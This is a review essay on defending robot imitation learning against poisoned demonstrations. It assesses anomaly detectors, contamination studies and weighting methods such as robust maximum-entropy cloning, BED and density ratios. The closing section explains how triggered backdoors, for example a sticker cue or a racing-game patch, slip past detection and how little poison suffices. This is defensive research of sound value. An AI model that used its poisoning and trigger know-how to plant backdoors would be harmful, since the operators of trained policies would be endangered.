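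Alipanah tried a VAE on poisoned demonstrations as an extension to a thesis mainly about the attack. The attack generates trajectories that perform as badly as possible while staying within the similarity bound ε of the expert. Both tasks take place on small grids. In Four Rooms, the agent has 50 steps to get through narrow passages to a goal in another room. In CliffWorld, it has 10 steps to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff.

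The encoder is a two-layer LSTM that reads the state-action pairs. The decoder is a single LSTM cell that takes a sample from the embedding and the true states, and reconstructs only the actions. Alipanah set β to 0.1 and used 64 embedding dimensions for Four Rooms and 128 for CliffWorld, to better capture CliffWorld's dynamics. Training took 1,000 passes through the data in Four Rooms and 100 in CliffWorld, and the loss levelled off in both.

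Giving the decoder the states seems sensible, because the embedding then only has to record how the demonstrator's choices differ from what the position alone would predict. The other settings are harder to justify. Alipanah writes that the chosen β encourages a disentangled embedding, in which each dimension captures a separate aspect of behaviour, but researchers normally raise β above 1 for that. A CliffWorld trajectory also has only ten squares and ten moves, so the embedding's 128 numbers could store all of it. An embedding this large and a penalty this small do little to make the network favour common patterns over rare ones.

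The thesis plots the embeddings in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects them onto the two directions in which they vary most. t-SNE arranges them in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close.

In Four Rooms, the expert trajectories form their own cluster in the PCA plot, and poisoned trajectories with larger ε lie further from it. The t-SNE plot shows tight, separate clusters for the expert and for different values of ε. In CliffWorld, the PCA plot shows some separation but a lot of overlap, and the t-SNE plot splits the expert trajectories into several small groups with poisoned ones scattered nearby. Alipanah suggests that Four Rooms has a clearer goal structure, while good and bad behaviour differ more subtly in CliffWorld.

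I think the choice of ε explains at least some of the difference. The Four Rooms plots use bounds of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 150 and 300, but Alipanah tested the attack itself only with bounds from 1 to 30. Four of the seven groups therefore come from attackers with more freedom than any in the main experiments. If the features counted visits to each square, two 50-step trajectories could differ by at most 50√2, or about 71, so the three largest bounds would not constrain the attacker. The CliffWorld plots use eight bounds from 0.1 to 100, and only the largest is above the range of 0.5 to 10 used to test the attack there. The clear separation in Four Rooms may therefore be due in large part to attacks that were barely constrained to look normal.

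The PCA plot is better evidence than the t-SNE plot, because any gap in a linear projection also exists in the full embedding, although the projection can hide other gaps. t-SNE doesn't preserve large distances, and with some settings it splits one continuous cloud of points into separate clusters. The tighter clusters in Four Rooms therefore add little to what the PCA plot already shows, and the fragments in CliffWorld may be partly an artefact.

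The colours in the plots also come from labels that a defender doesn't have. Without them, a defender would have to guess which of the many small groups in CliffWorld were clean. Alipanah, who calls the findings preliminary, gives no anomaly score, threshold, detection rate or false alarm rate, and doesn't state the mix of expert and poisoned trajectories in the training data. If the network trained on groups of equal size, like those in the Four Rooms plots, seven out of eight trajectories were poisoned, and the experts would have been the outliers.

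### OIL-AD

Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, go further and measure how well a learned model separates normal from abnormal decisions. They start from behaviour cloning with a transformer, a network that can use earlier steps of the sequence when it predicts an action. Just before its output, the network computes one number q(s, a) for each possible action, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

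π(a | s) = exp q(s, a) / Σ_b exp q(s, b)

Wang and colleagues treat q as a Q function, which in reinforcement learning is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Averaging over the actions then gives a value for the state:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) q(s, a)

They derive two features from these. Action optimality compares the q of each action taken with the best q available, and equals minus the area between the two curves. It is zero if the demonstrator always takes the action with the highest q, and worse actions lower it more. Sequential association is the rank correlation between v(sₜ) and time, which is 1 if the value rises at every step. The second half of training adds a loss to raise this correlation on normal trajectories.

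The extra loss is based on a proof that, under certain conditions, state values rise along an optimal trajectory. These conditions hold, for example, in a deterministic environment where every step carries the same penalty until the agent reaches the goal. Real demonstrations often break this pattern. If an honest operator drops the brick and picks it up again, the value should fall and then recover, so a useful correction can look anomalous.

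The term "value function" also fits v only loosely. Adding the same number to every q(s, a) in a state changes v(s) but not the action probabilities, so imitation alone can't determine v. The extra loss can shift v up or down in each state until it rises over time, which makes v closer to a measure of progress than an estimate of reward. Wang and colleagues compared v with true values in a simulated taxi game and found a rank correlation of 0.997 on expert trajectories. A high correlation is expected there, because both quantities should rise from start to finish. The correlation of 0.708 on trajectories with six random actions, about 31% of the average length, is more informative. It suggests that v still tracks true value on these trajectories, though much less exactly.

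The method computes both features over sliding windows and uses an isolation forest, fitted to normal windows, to separate normal behaviour from anomalies. Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated moon landings in LunarLander, taxi trips in Chengdu, China, and cargo ships and tankers in Australia's Bass Strait. They generated two types of anomaly for each. Policy anomalies came from a worse lander or from detours that replaced 60% of a route. Perturbed anomalies came from random actions by taxis or from noise in the recorded states of landers and ships. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

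| Data | Anomaly | OIL-AD | LSTM autoencoder | Isolation forest on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Policy | 99.8 | 96.4 | 21.1 |
| LunarLander | Perturbed | 98.0 | 96.6 | 55.0 |
| Taxis | Policy | 80.4 | 62.8 | 35.4 |
| Taxis | Perturbed | 80.4 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Ships | Policy | 39.6 | 31.3 | 19.2 |
| Ships | Perturbed | 45.5 | 23.1 | 17.3 |

The scores fall as normal behaviour becomes more varied. All the normal landings come from one trained program with one goal, and on these a plain LSTM autoencoder does almost as well as OIL-AD. The taxis had three destinations and had to follow roads, while the ships had many destinations and sailed on open water. Demonstrations from a dozen operators moving a brick are probably more varied than the landings but less varied than the ships' routes.

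The learned features matter more than the method that draws the boundary. On LunarLander's policy anomalies, the local outlier factor scored 22.2 with the raw data and 90.6 with the two learned features. The two training losses also work better together, with F1 averaging 74.0 across the six tests, compared with 57.6 for the imitation loss alone and 35.9 for the value loss alone.

Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of 63.9% and a precision of 28.7% on the ships' detours, with anomalies making up 9.1% of the data. This implies a false alarm rate of about 16%. If only 1% of the ships were anomalous, precision would drop to about 4%. The same calculation gives about 17% for the taxis' detours.

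These results probably overstate how well the method would defend against poisoning. The network trained on between 1,291 and 8,000 trajectories, all normal, so it had a large clean reference set. Wang and colleagues tuned the parameters of every method for the best F1 score, which requires labelled anomalies. They also made the anomalies themselves, including taxi detours that added 20 grid squares and were not designed to avoid detection. OIL-AD also needs a short list of possible actions, so it would need changes to handle the continuous motor commands of a robot arm.

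### When the training data contains the poison

A defender with only a mixed dataset has to train the model of normal behaviour on the same recordings that the model will score. Suppose 1,000 recordings pass through the same state just before the arm releases the brick, and in 20 of them the gripper opens too early. A policy that fits this data perfectly gives early opening a probability of 0.02 in that state, so the step scores −log 0.02, or 3.9, and stands out.

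Suppose those 20 recordings also show a coloured sticker at the edge of the image. A flexible network can learn that the gripper always opens early when the sticker is visible. It then gives early opening a probability of 1, and the step scores zero. A triggered backdoor relies on the same kind of association, so the better the policy learns the backdoor, the more normal the poisoned actions look under its own likelihood score. An autoencoder can fail similarly if it has enough capacity to learn the rare trajectories along with the common ones.

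Experiments outside robotics show how large the loss can be. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on sensor readings from a water treatment testbed. They contaminated the normal training data by adding attack readings or adding noise to normal readings. Contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the size of the clean training set. The table shows seven of the detectors, with the worst result calculated from the largest reported drop.

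| Detector | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1, contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Distance to fifth neighbour | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The LSTM autoencoder was the best detector on clean data, but adding randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of the training set halved its F1 score. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually and reached its lowest score at 10%. The two neighbour methods did even worse, as expected from the masking problem.

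The LSTM result may not carry over directly to demonstrations. Ozbek and colleagues appended individual attack readings to the end of the normal sequence and then cut the sequence into windows of 30, so the contaminated windows were mostly jumbles of unrelated moments. A saboteur's recording is a coherent sequence and could do more or less damage. Ozbek and colleagues also reset every threshold on clean, labelled data after training, which a defender with only a mixed dataset couldn't do.

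*COMET* (2026) is more encouraging. Its time-series detector stores learned patterns and scores new data by its average distance to several of the nearest ones. The paper reports that the detector remained robust on four of five datasets when synthetic anomalies were added to 5%, 10% and 25% of the training steps. It attributes this to the anomalies being sparse and varied, so that they had little effect on the stored patterns. A saboteur's near-copies would lack that variety, and 20 of them would repeatedly train the detector on the same pattern.

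Tests on trajectories are scarcer. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its method on driving data. Under simulated precipitation, the method reached F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.61 for an LSTM. The paper also varies which types of anomaly the expert training set contains, because real driving records are likely to include some kinds of bad driving and lack others. A defender with a mixed dataset faces a similar problem, except that poisoned trajectories are designed to mislead a learner and the bad driving was not.

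### Keeping the model from learning the poison

Several remedies for contaminated training data exist, although I know of no test of them on deliberately poisoned demonstrations. *RoCA* (2025), a paper on contaminated time series, describes three. A soft boundary lets some of the training data fall outside the normal region without influencing that region. Refinement trains a model, drops the items with the largest errors and trains again. Latent outlier exposure uses the suspect items as examples of abnormal data. *RoCA* argues that soft boundaries are too lenient and that refinement discards suspect items that the model could learn from. It also notes that nobody had shown latent outlier exposure to work on time series.

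Refinement, also called trimming and refitting, is the easiest to apply to demonstrations, but it depends on the first model. Suppose the first model has already learned to reproduce 20 poisoned recordings out of 1,000. Trimming the 50 recordings with the highest scores then removes only clean but unusual ones, raising the contamination rate from 2.0% to 2.1%. After five such rounds, the rate would be 2.7% and much of the useful variety would be gone.

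Early stopping tries to avoid this by scoring the data before the network has learned the rare patterns. Masakuna and colleagues use only the first ten training iterations of an autoencoder. After each iteration, they measure the cosine similarity between every item and its reconstruction, which depends on the direction of the two vectors and not on their size. They then calculate how much the changes in similarity vary from one iteration to the next:

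σᵢ = standard deviation of (sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ − sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) over t = 1, …, 10

Here sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the similarity for item i after iteration t. Anomalies should have unusual values of σᵢ because their reconstructions are less stable. An isolation forest picks out those items, and the detector trains on the rest.

Across eight detectors and ten datasets, this cleaning improved F1 by 11.2% on average. It kept at least 90% of the normal data, but it also removed items from uncontaminated datasets and stopped working when contamination was high. If it removed 10% of the honest recordings in the brick dataset, it would raise 98 false alarms, and precision would be only 17% even if it caught all 20 poisoned recordings. That may be acceptable for cleaning a large dataset, but not if the discarded recordings contain the only examples of how to recover from a mistake.

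The method also relies on the network learning the poisoned behaviour late in training, which seems plausible when the deviation is rare and complicated. But a trigger that always comes with the same action is a simple pattern, and a network may learn it early.

A small model has less capacity to learn rare patterns at any stage. This probably explains why the F1 score of PCA, which can be used as a simple linear autoencoder, fell by at most 0.045 in the water treatment tests. But PCA detected attacks less well with clean data, missing 31% of attack readings, while the LSTM autoencoder missed 20% of attack windows. Ozbek and colleagues also cite earlier work by Rubinstein and others in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors. A small model may resist accidental contamination much better than it resists an attacker who knows that the defender uses it.

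A defender can also train several models on different parts of the data. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) divides the training set at random into subsets, trains a model on each and has every model score the whole set. The models' scores should be similar for common patterns, which occur in every subset, and differ for rare ones. If a saboteur contributes three recordings and the defender makes five subsets, at least two of the models never train on the poison. With 20 near-copies, each subset would contain about four, and all five models could learn the poison and score it as normal. Dividing the data by contributor would keep one saboteur's recordings together, but it would also make an honest operator's style look suspicious.

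## Weighting demonstrations by how well they agree

Trimming and refitting alternates between training a model and dropping demonstrations. Some methods do both in a single optimisation. They give every demonstration a weight that scales its influence on the policy and adjust the weights and the policy together, so a demonstration that conflicts with the rest loses influence during training. The defender gets a policy and a list of suspect demonstrations from the same run.

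### Robust maximum entropy behaviour cloning

In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) used three steps to build a method that weights demonstrations by how well they agree. Hussein and colleagues later tested the method on a robot.

It starts with feature matching. The policy π has to reproduce the demonstrators' average value of every feature fᵢ:

Σₛ p̃(s) Σₐ π̃(a | s) fᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ p̃(s) Σₐ π(a | s) fᵢ(s, a)

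Here p̃(s) is the share of recorded steps that fall in state s, and π̃(a | s) is how often the demonstrators took action a there. If one feature records whether the arm goes left at an obstacle, and the demonstrators went left 60% of the time, the policy must also go left 60% of the time. Both sides use the demonstrators' states, so the method never runs the policy in a simulator. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning also matches features, but it has to work out which states the new policy would visit.

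Many policies can match the same averages. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond the averages:

H(π) = −Σₛ p̃(s) Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action in a given state, and it is highest if the policy chooses at random. To solve this problem, attach a multiplier λᵢ to each feature constraint and another to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to π(a | s) to zero. Then log π(a | s) equals Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(s, a) plus a term that depends only on the state, so

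π(a | s) = exp(Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(s, a)) / z(s),

where z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is ordinary multinomial logistic regression, and finding the multipliers is the same as finding the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely. The highest entropy that the constraints allow equals the lowest average negative log-likelihood that a policy of this form can reach.

The last step adds a weight w_d between 0 and 1 for each demonstration d and chooses the weights that make this highest entropy as low as possible. Because of the equality with the likelihood, the whole problem becomes

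minimise (1/M) Σ_d w_d ℓ_d(λ) over w and λ, with 0 ≤ w_d ≤ 1 and Σ_d w_d = M,

where ℓ_d(λ) is the average of −log π(a | s) over the steps of demonstration d. This is the likelihood score that a behaviour cloning policy gives a trajectory. For any fixed policy, the sum is lowest when the M demonstrations with the lowest scores have weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The method is therefore a form of trimming in which the policy and the choice of what to trim depend on each other.

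The user has to supply M, the number of demonstrations they can trust. Without this constraint, the solution would be to set every weight to zero and learn nothing.

### Tests on a grid, two control tasks and a robot

The smallest test used a 5 by 5 grid in which the agent walks from the lower left corner to the upper right. Hussein and colleagues mixed correct paths with adversarial and random ones:

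| Demonstrations | Weight of each correct one | Weight of each bad one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 0.5 | none present | 100% |
| 2 correct, 1 adversarial | 0.5 | 0 | 83% |
| 2 correct, 3 random | 0.5 | 0 | 92% |

The weights add up to 1, so they are probably the w_d values divided by M = 2. In both tests with bad demonstrations, the results table lists the same path for the two correct ones. Unless this is a misprint, they were identical, which is the easiest kind of agreement to detect. The duplication might also explain why accuracy fell below 100% even though the bad demonstrations had zero weight, since one path covers fewer squares than two different ones.

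The next tests used Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself up. Each dataset had six demonstrations, some with reversed actions. Hussein and colleagues first made the reversed demonstrations by swapping the action labels in recorded expert data, so the good and bad demonstrations contained the same states with opposite actions. For the later paper, they ran the reversed actions in the simulator instead. The car then went through different states, which probably gave the method fewer direct contradictions to use.

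With six correct demonstrations, Hussein and colleagues found that their method and plain behaviour cloning did worse than three competitors related to inverse reinforcement learning, which also had 1.5 million simulated steps to practise on. With four correct and two reversed demonstrations, their method gave the reversed ones zero weight and maintained its performance, while the others got worse. When most demonstrations were reversed, every method did about as badly as a random policy. Their method may have learned either to act randomly or to always push the car the wrong way. The reward can't distinguish the two, because the car never leaves the valley in either case.

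The robot's task was to make tea. Three participants gave 12 demonstrations each, adding a tea bag, water, milk and sugar in any order and then stirring. Adversarial demonstrations left out an ingredient. With no adversarial demonstrations, both the weighted method and behaviour cloning chose the correct next action every time. Behaviour cloning got worse as adversarial demonstrations were added, while the weighted method kept its accuracy until they outnumbered the correct ones. In *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning*, Hussein and Begum applied the same kind of weighting to videos of making tea and salad, and report that it worked with up to 40% incorrect demonstrations.

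The random paths in the grid are the exception to this pattern, because the method detected them even though they outnumbered the correct paths by three to two. Random paths differ from each other as well as from the correct ones, so no selection that includes them has low entropy. In contrast, reversed actions all follow the same wrong rule, and tea without milk is wrong in the same way each time.

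### A two-state example

Suppose five operators send one recording each, and only two moments matter. At an obstacle, the arm goes left or right. At the square, it sets the brick down lengthwise or crosswise. Three recordings show left and lengthwise, and two show right and crosswise. If there is a separate feature for every combination of state and action, the best policy simply copies the weighted frequencies. With q for the share of the total weight held by the group of three, the entropy in each state is

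h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is zero when all the weight is on one group and highest, at 0.69, when the weight is evenly split. The best selection depends on M:

| M | Selection with the lowest entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two from the left group, or both from the right group | 0 |
| 3 | All three from the left group | 0 |
| 4 | All three from the left group and one from the right | 0.56 |
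| 5 | Everything | 0.67 |

With M = 3, the method keeps the left group and discards the right. This is correct if a saboteur produced the right group. If going right is just another good way around the obstacle, the method has discarded two honest demonstrations. If three saboteurs went left and two honest operators went right, it has kept the poisoned demonstrations. The calculation is identical in all three cases because it uses only the recorded states and actions, with no information about which demonstrations are good.

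Setting M low is risky, even though it means trusting fewer demonstrations. In the row for M = 2, two poisoned demonstrations agree with each other perfectly, so they are as good a selection as two honest ones, and the outcome depends on where the solver starts. More generally, suppose H honest demonstrations are perfectly consistent with each other, P poisoned ones are too, and the two groups conflict. The method then selects only honest demonstrations when P < M ≤ H, which is possible only if honest demonstrations outnumber poisoned ones.

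But honest operators rarely agree perfectly. Suppose one of the three who go left sets the brick down crosswise. With M = 3, keeping the three honest recordings gives an entropy of 0 at the obstacle and 0.64 at the square. Keeping that operator's recording with the two that go right gives 0.64 at the obstacle and 0 at the square. The two selections tie, even though most recordings are honest and M equals the number of honest ones.

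Hussein and colleagues use sequential quadratic programming, which can also miss the best selection because it improves the weights step by step and may stop at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. In the original example with M = 3, selecting both recordings from the right group and one from the left gives an entropy of 0.64, and any small shift of weight towards the left group raises it. A solver that starts close to this selection will stay there. Mikulis-Borsoi (2026), in *Optimal Robust Maximum Entropy Behavioral Cloning*, replaces the solver with a mixed-integer program that guarantees the best selection for a given M. The thesis also corrects errors in the earlier formulations and extends the approach to continuous actions, which a robot arm needs. But guaranteeing an optimum does not solve the problem when the poisoned selection is also optimal. Mikulis-Borsoi still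 found the results sensitive to M and reports failures when the bad demonstrations were correlated.

### What the honest majority has to cover

Methods that weight demonstrations by agreement assume that honest demonstrations outnumber poisoned ones. This assumption may fail in particular states even when it holds for the dataset as a whole.

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 recordings, 20 of them poisoned, and the brick tips onto its side in 15 of the honest ones. The saboteur tips the brick in all 20 of his and then does something harmful with it, but otherwise behaves normally. Poisoned recordings make up 2% of the data but 57% of the recordings with a tipped brick. With M correctly set to 980, the method has to discard 20 recordings. Discarding the 15 honest recordings with a tipped brick resolves the conflict as fully as discarding the 20 poisoned ones, and it leaves five discards for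 resolving other disagreements. The method would therefore favor discarding the honest recordings.

Clumsy operators can cause the same problem by accident. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, raise this objection to BCND (behavioural cloning from noisy demonstrations), an earlier method that weights each state-action pair by the probability the learned policy assigns to it. An operator who can't get the gripper into place may repeat the wrong action in the same state until wrong actions there outnumber right ones, and BCND then gives the wrong ones more weight. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the same effect in datasets where bad demonstrations are the most common kind. Giving each demonstration a single weight limits the clumsy operator's influence, because repeated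 failures within a demonstration count only once, but it doesn't help with the tipped brick.

A demonstration can also avoid conflict by visiting states that no other demonstration visits. If the features treat every state separately, the actions in those states fit the policy perfectly and add no entropy. The method can detect such a demonstration only if the features connect those states to ones that other demonstrations visit.

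### Behaviour cloning for error discovery

Sojib and Begum extended the idea to camera images and continuous motor commands by replacing the hand-written features with a neural network. They state their assumptions openly: correct demonstrations are in the majority, and they resemble each other, while incorrect ones vary. Their method, behaviour cloning for error discovery (BED), minimises

L = Σᵢ wᵢ (c·Eᵢ + h·‖G − gᵢ‖ + q·‖Z − ζᵢ‖) + k (mN − Σᵢ wᵢ)²

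over the policy and the weights of all N demonstrations. Eᵢ is the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. The vector gᵢ is the network's embedding of the last state, and ζᵢ is the sequence of embeddings along the whole path, stretched or shortened to a common length. G and Z are weighted averages of these over all demonstrations. The constants c, h, q and k set the importance of each term. In their main tests Sojib and Begum set h to zero, because the path already includes its end point and some participants had kept recording after finishing the task.

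The parameter m is the share of demonstrations the user believes are correct, and it serves the same purpose as M. Raising the weight of demonstration i increases the loss if the expression in the first brackets exceeds 2k(mN − Σᵢ wᵢ), and reduces it otherwise. Training therefore pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, and the method rounds the weights to produce a list of demonstrations to keep.

To test it, Sojib and Begum collected 1,200 demonstrations, mostly from 15 people who had never worked with robots and who steered the arm with a phone. They sorted the bad demonstrations into three types: those where the operator struggled but finished the task, those where the operator failed, and those with deliberate errors, such as picking up a spoon efficiently and then throwing it on the table. The test sets for five tasks contained 20% bad demonstrations of one type, and they set m to 0.8, the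 correct value.

Across the five tasks, BED detected 92% of the demonstrations in which the operator struggled, 86% of the failures and 74% of the deliberate errors. In a task that involved moving a can, it detected only 17 of 30 deliberate errors. Sojib and Begum explain that an expert who pursues the wrong goal still moves much like an expert who pursues the right one. The deliberate errors did the least damage in most tasks, but they most resemble what a saboteur would do, and nobody had designed them to avoid detection.

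The comparison is also confounded, because the paper's first author gave the correct demonstrations for all tasks but one, while the struggles and failures came from lay users. BED may partly have learned to recognise the first author's style. In the simulated tasks, the first author also made the deliberate errors, so style was less of a clue. Detection was still perfect for lifting a block but much worse for the can task.

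Filtering made a large difference to the final policy. The table gives success rates for a policy trained on clean data, on data with 20% failed demonstrations, and on the same mixed data after BED removed the demonstrations it flagged.

| Task | Clean data | 20% failures | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block (simulated) | 99% | 71% | 90% |
| Move a can (simulated) | 69% | 59% | 67% |
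| Fit a nut on a peg (simulated) | 57% | 23% | 52% |
| Close a drawer (real robot) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Pick up a spoon (real robot) | 100% | 20% | 100% |

#### When m is wrong

If the method keeps exactly the share m of demonstrations, a wrong guess at m guarantees some errors. With 150 demonstrations, 15 of them bad, an m of 0.6 discards 60, including at least 45 of the 135 correct ones. If m is too high, the method must keep some bad demonstrations.

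Sojib and Begum varied both m and the number of bad demonstrations for the can task, and they report few misses throughout. With m = 0.8 and 60 bad demonstrations out of 150, they report none. But keeping 120 demonstrations when only 90 are good would mean keeping at least 30 bad ones. Either the penalty was soft enough for BED to discard many more than m implies, or the table counts something other than misses.

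Sojib and Begum also tried setting m to zero to remove the need for a guess. With 15 to 60 bad demonstrations, BED then missed at most five and wrongly discarded two or three correct ones. This would be very useful, but the printed loss doesn't explain it. With m = 0, every term is zero or positive, so setting all the weights to zero gives the lowest loss. They note that this happens on three simulated walking tasks where they use only the action term. The good separation on the can task may depend on when training stops, which would make it hard to rely on elsewhere.

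### Dropping segments instead of whole demonstrations

Sojib and colleagues later used BED as a first stage, to select the good recordings for their Mahalanobis distance. The user chooses ρ, the number of segments to drop, and the method removes those with the highest scores. This can recover the good part of a rejected demonstration and remove a mistake from an accepted one.

In simulation the extra stage added little. Average success was 71% when BED dropped whole demonstrations and 73% when the method dropped segments. On the real arm, with 40 good and 20 flawed demonstrations, success rose from 45% to 70%.

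In the real-arm experiment, however, a policy trained only on the 40 good demonstrations succeeded in just 15% of trials, the same as one trained on all 60. Since removing every flawed demonstration didn't help, it is unclear why BED's approximate filtering should triple the success rate. The two 15% figures come from 20 trials each and the others from 40, so chance may account for some of the gap. The good segments of flawed demonstrations may also have supplied variety that the policy needed.

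Like M and m, ρ has to be about right. For the nut task, which had 70 demonstrations of two segments each, dropping 40 segments gave the best policy. With fewer dropped, the data still contained mistakes, and with more dropped, there was too little left to learn from. Finding this value required training and testing a policy for each candidate. That is possible when the aim is a better success rate, but a defender can't tune ρ this way against a triggered backdoor, because leaving the poison in hardly changes the success rate.

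Sojib and colleagues also tested a case that resembles the two-state example. A robot had to move a pot. It took the left handle in 20 demonstrations, took the right handle in 20, and made errors in another 20. BED flagged all 20 bad demonstrations and neither of the good groups. Its learned embedding placed the two grasps together, probably because everything after the grasp was similar. So a learned representation can treat different ways of doing a task as equivalent. It is less clear whether BED would flag 20 bad demonstrations that all made the same small error, since their embeddings might also merge with those of the good ones.

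### Density ratios from a clean reference set

A defender with a clean reference set doesn't have to assume an honest majority. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, weight each trajectory by how much more common it is in clean data than in the mixed dataset. If a share δ of the dataset is poisoned, the ideal weight is

w(τ) = p_clean(τ) / p(τ) = 1 / (1 − δ + δ·p_bad(τ)/p_clean(τ)),

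where p_clean, p_bad and p are the probabilities of the trajectory in the clean, poisoned and mixed data. A trajectory that only an attacker would produce gets a weight of zero. One that only an honest operator would produce gets 1/(1 − δ), or 1.02 at a contamination rate of 2%.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, so the method trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell reference trajectories from those in the mixed dataset. If its training batches contain equal numbers of both, a trajectory's estimated weight is d/(1 − d), where d is the probability the discriminator gives that the trajectory came from the reference set. The method limits the weight to between 0.001 and 2, then trains the policy by behaviour cloning with the weights fixed.

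At low contamination rates, the formula only slightly reduces the weight of a careful attacker's trajectories. With δ at 2%, a trajectory that the attacker is ten times as likely to produce as an honest operator still has an ideal weight of 0.85. The weight falls to 0.34 at a hundred times as likely and 0.05 at a thousand. As with precision, most trajectories that look somewhat suspicious are honest when poison is rare, so a correct weighting has to keep most of their influence.

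Pandian and Baheri tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, with 20% to 100% of the trajectories corrupted. They corrupted trajectories by adding noise to the actions or recorded states, shuffling the next states in the later part of a trajectory, or turning positive rewards negative. Their reference set contained 20% of the expert trajectories, which is a lot to check by hand. The weighted policy kept more than 80% of its performance on clean data at up to 60% contamination, while plain behaviour cloning lost about eight percentage points for every ten-point increase in contamination. When there was little state corruption, the weighted policy sometimes did 3–7% worse than the best alternative.

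These corruptions are mostly random and easy to spot, and the lowest contamination rate is ten times that of the brick dataset. Reversing the rewards doesn't change the states and actions that behaviour cloning learns from, so giving those trajectories less weight only wastes good data. Pandian and Baheri report the final policies' rewards but not how well the weights separated corrupted trajectories from clean ones.

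The results at 100% contamination are hard to explain. When every trajectory is corrupted in the same way, there are no clean ones to favour, and giving them all the same small weight only rescales the loss. The weighted policy should then perform about as well as plain behaviour cloning. But with noise added to every trajectory's actions, it scored above 10,000 on one robot, while plain behaviour cloning scored about 2,500. Pandian and Baheri state that the reference set guides the weights and doesn't train the policy, so it shouldn't explain the gap. The results at lower contamination deserve some caution until somebody reproduces them.

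The paper also proves an error bound that doesn't depend on the contamination rate δ, as long as the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − δ). A limit of 2 therefore covers contamination up to 50%. The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments with more contamination than that, but cutting all the clean weights from 5 to 2 would do little harm in practice, since the corrupted trajectories would still count for far less.

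The methods in this section ask for different things from the defender:

| Method | What the defender must supply | Bad data in the tests | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust maximum entropy | Number of trusted demonstrations, M | Reversed or random actions, missing ingredients | All or nothing |
| BED | Share of correct demonstrations, m | Lay users' mistakes, deliberate errors | All or nothing after rounding |
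| BED with segment scores | m and the number of segments to drop, ρ | Lay users' mistakes, imitated mistakes | All or nothing per segment |
| Density ratio | Clean reference set | Noise, shuffled states, reversed rewards | 0.001 to 2 |

### Discarding or down-weighting

Reducing a suspect demonstration's weight can be a good compromise when the defender isn't sure whether it is poisoned, but how well this works depends on what the other demonstrations contain. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 recordings open the gripper too early in the same state, so a policy that copies the frequencies opens it too early 2% of the time in that state. If the poisoned recordings have a weight of 0.1, this falls to about 0.2%.

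If the poisoned recordings also contain a trigger, they are the only source of information about the triggered state. A flexible policy that trains for long enough will then open early whenever it sees the trigger, whether those recordings have a weight of 1 or 0.001. A lower weight makes the policy learn the backdoor more slowly, but only a weight of zero prevents it.

The same property makes down-weighting attractive for honest data. If the detector flags the only recording that shows how to pick up a brick that has fallen off the table, the policy can still learn the skill if the recording is given a low weight rather than discarded, because no other recording contradicts it.

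Whether to down-weight or discard suspicious demonstrations therefore depends on which error the defender fears more. Down-weighting suits a laboratory that mainly expects accidents, since most mistakes happen in states where many other recordings show the right action. A laboratory that expects a triggered backdoor has to discard every suspicious recording in full, even if only one segment looks wrong, because whoever tampered with that segment may have altered others more carefully.

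## Hidden triggers and the traces they leave in a trained policy

A laboratory that wants to discard the recordings behind a triggered backdoor may not be able to identify them by the movements alone. Suppose it has 1,000 recordings of an arm carrying a brick around an obstacle. In the 980 honest ones, the arm goes left and right equally often. In the other 20, added by a saboteur, the arm always goes left and there is a coloured sticker on the table.

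| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 20 | 0 |
| No sticker | 490 | 490 |

The 20 paths are as good as the other 490 on the left, so they look normal by both the distances between paths and the likelihoods of actions. Stickers are also normal on a workshop table, and only the link between the sticker and going left is unusual. A policy that learns this link may go left whenever the sticker is in view, even if something blocks the left side.

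The laboratory could easily test the link if it knew about the sticker, since 20 unrelated recordings would all go left only about once in a million times. But camera images contain a huge number of details that could serve as a cue. Out of ten million details that each appear in 20 recordings, about ten would, by chance, appear only in recordings that go left.

### How little poison is enough

The racing-game attack by Kalra and colleagues relies on such a link, because the patch appears only in frames where the expert accelerated. Poisoning 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the data, was enough to install the backdoor. A less conspicuous patch of random noise made the policy accelerate about 80% of the time. The policy's ordinary driving hardly got worse until the patch appeared in 70–80% of the acceleration frames.

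Brief exposure to a trigger can do harm. When the red patch appeared at 100 random moments, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795. When it appeared at 100 moments when the policy gave a different action a probability close to 1, the average reward fell to −4,732. A safety test that shows a suspected trigger at random times could therefore miss most of the harm it can cause.

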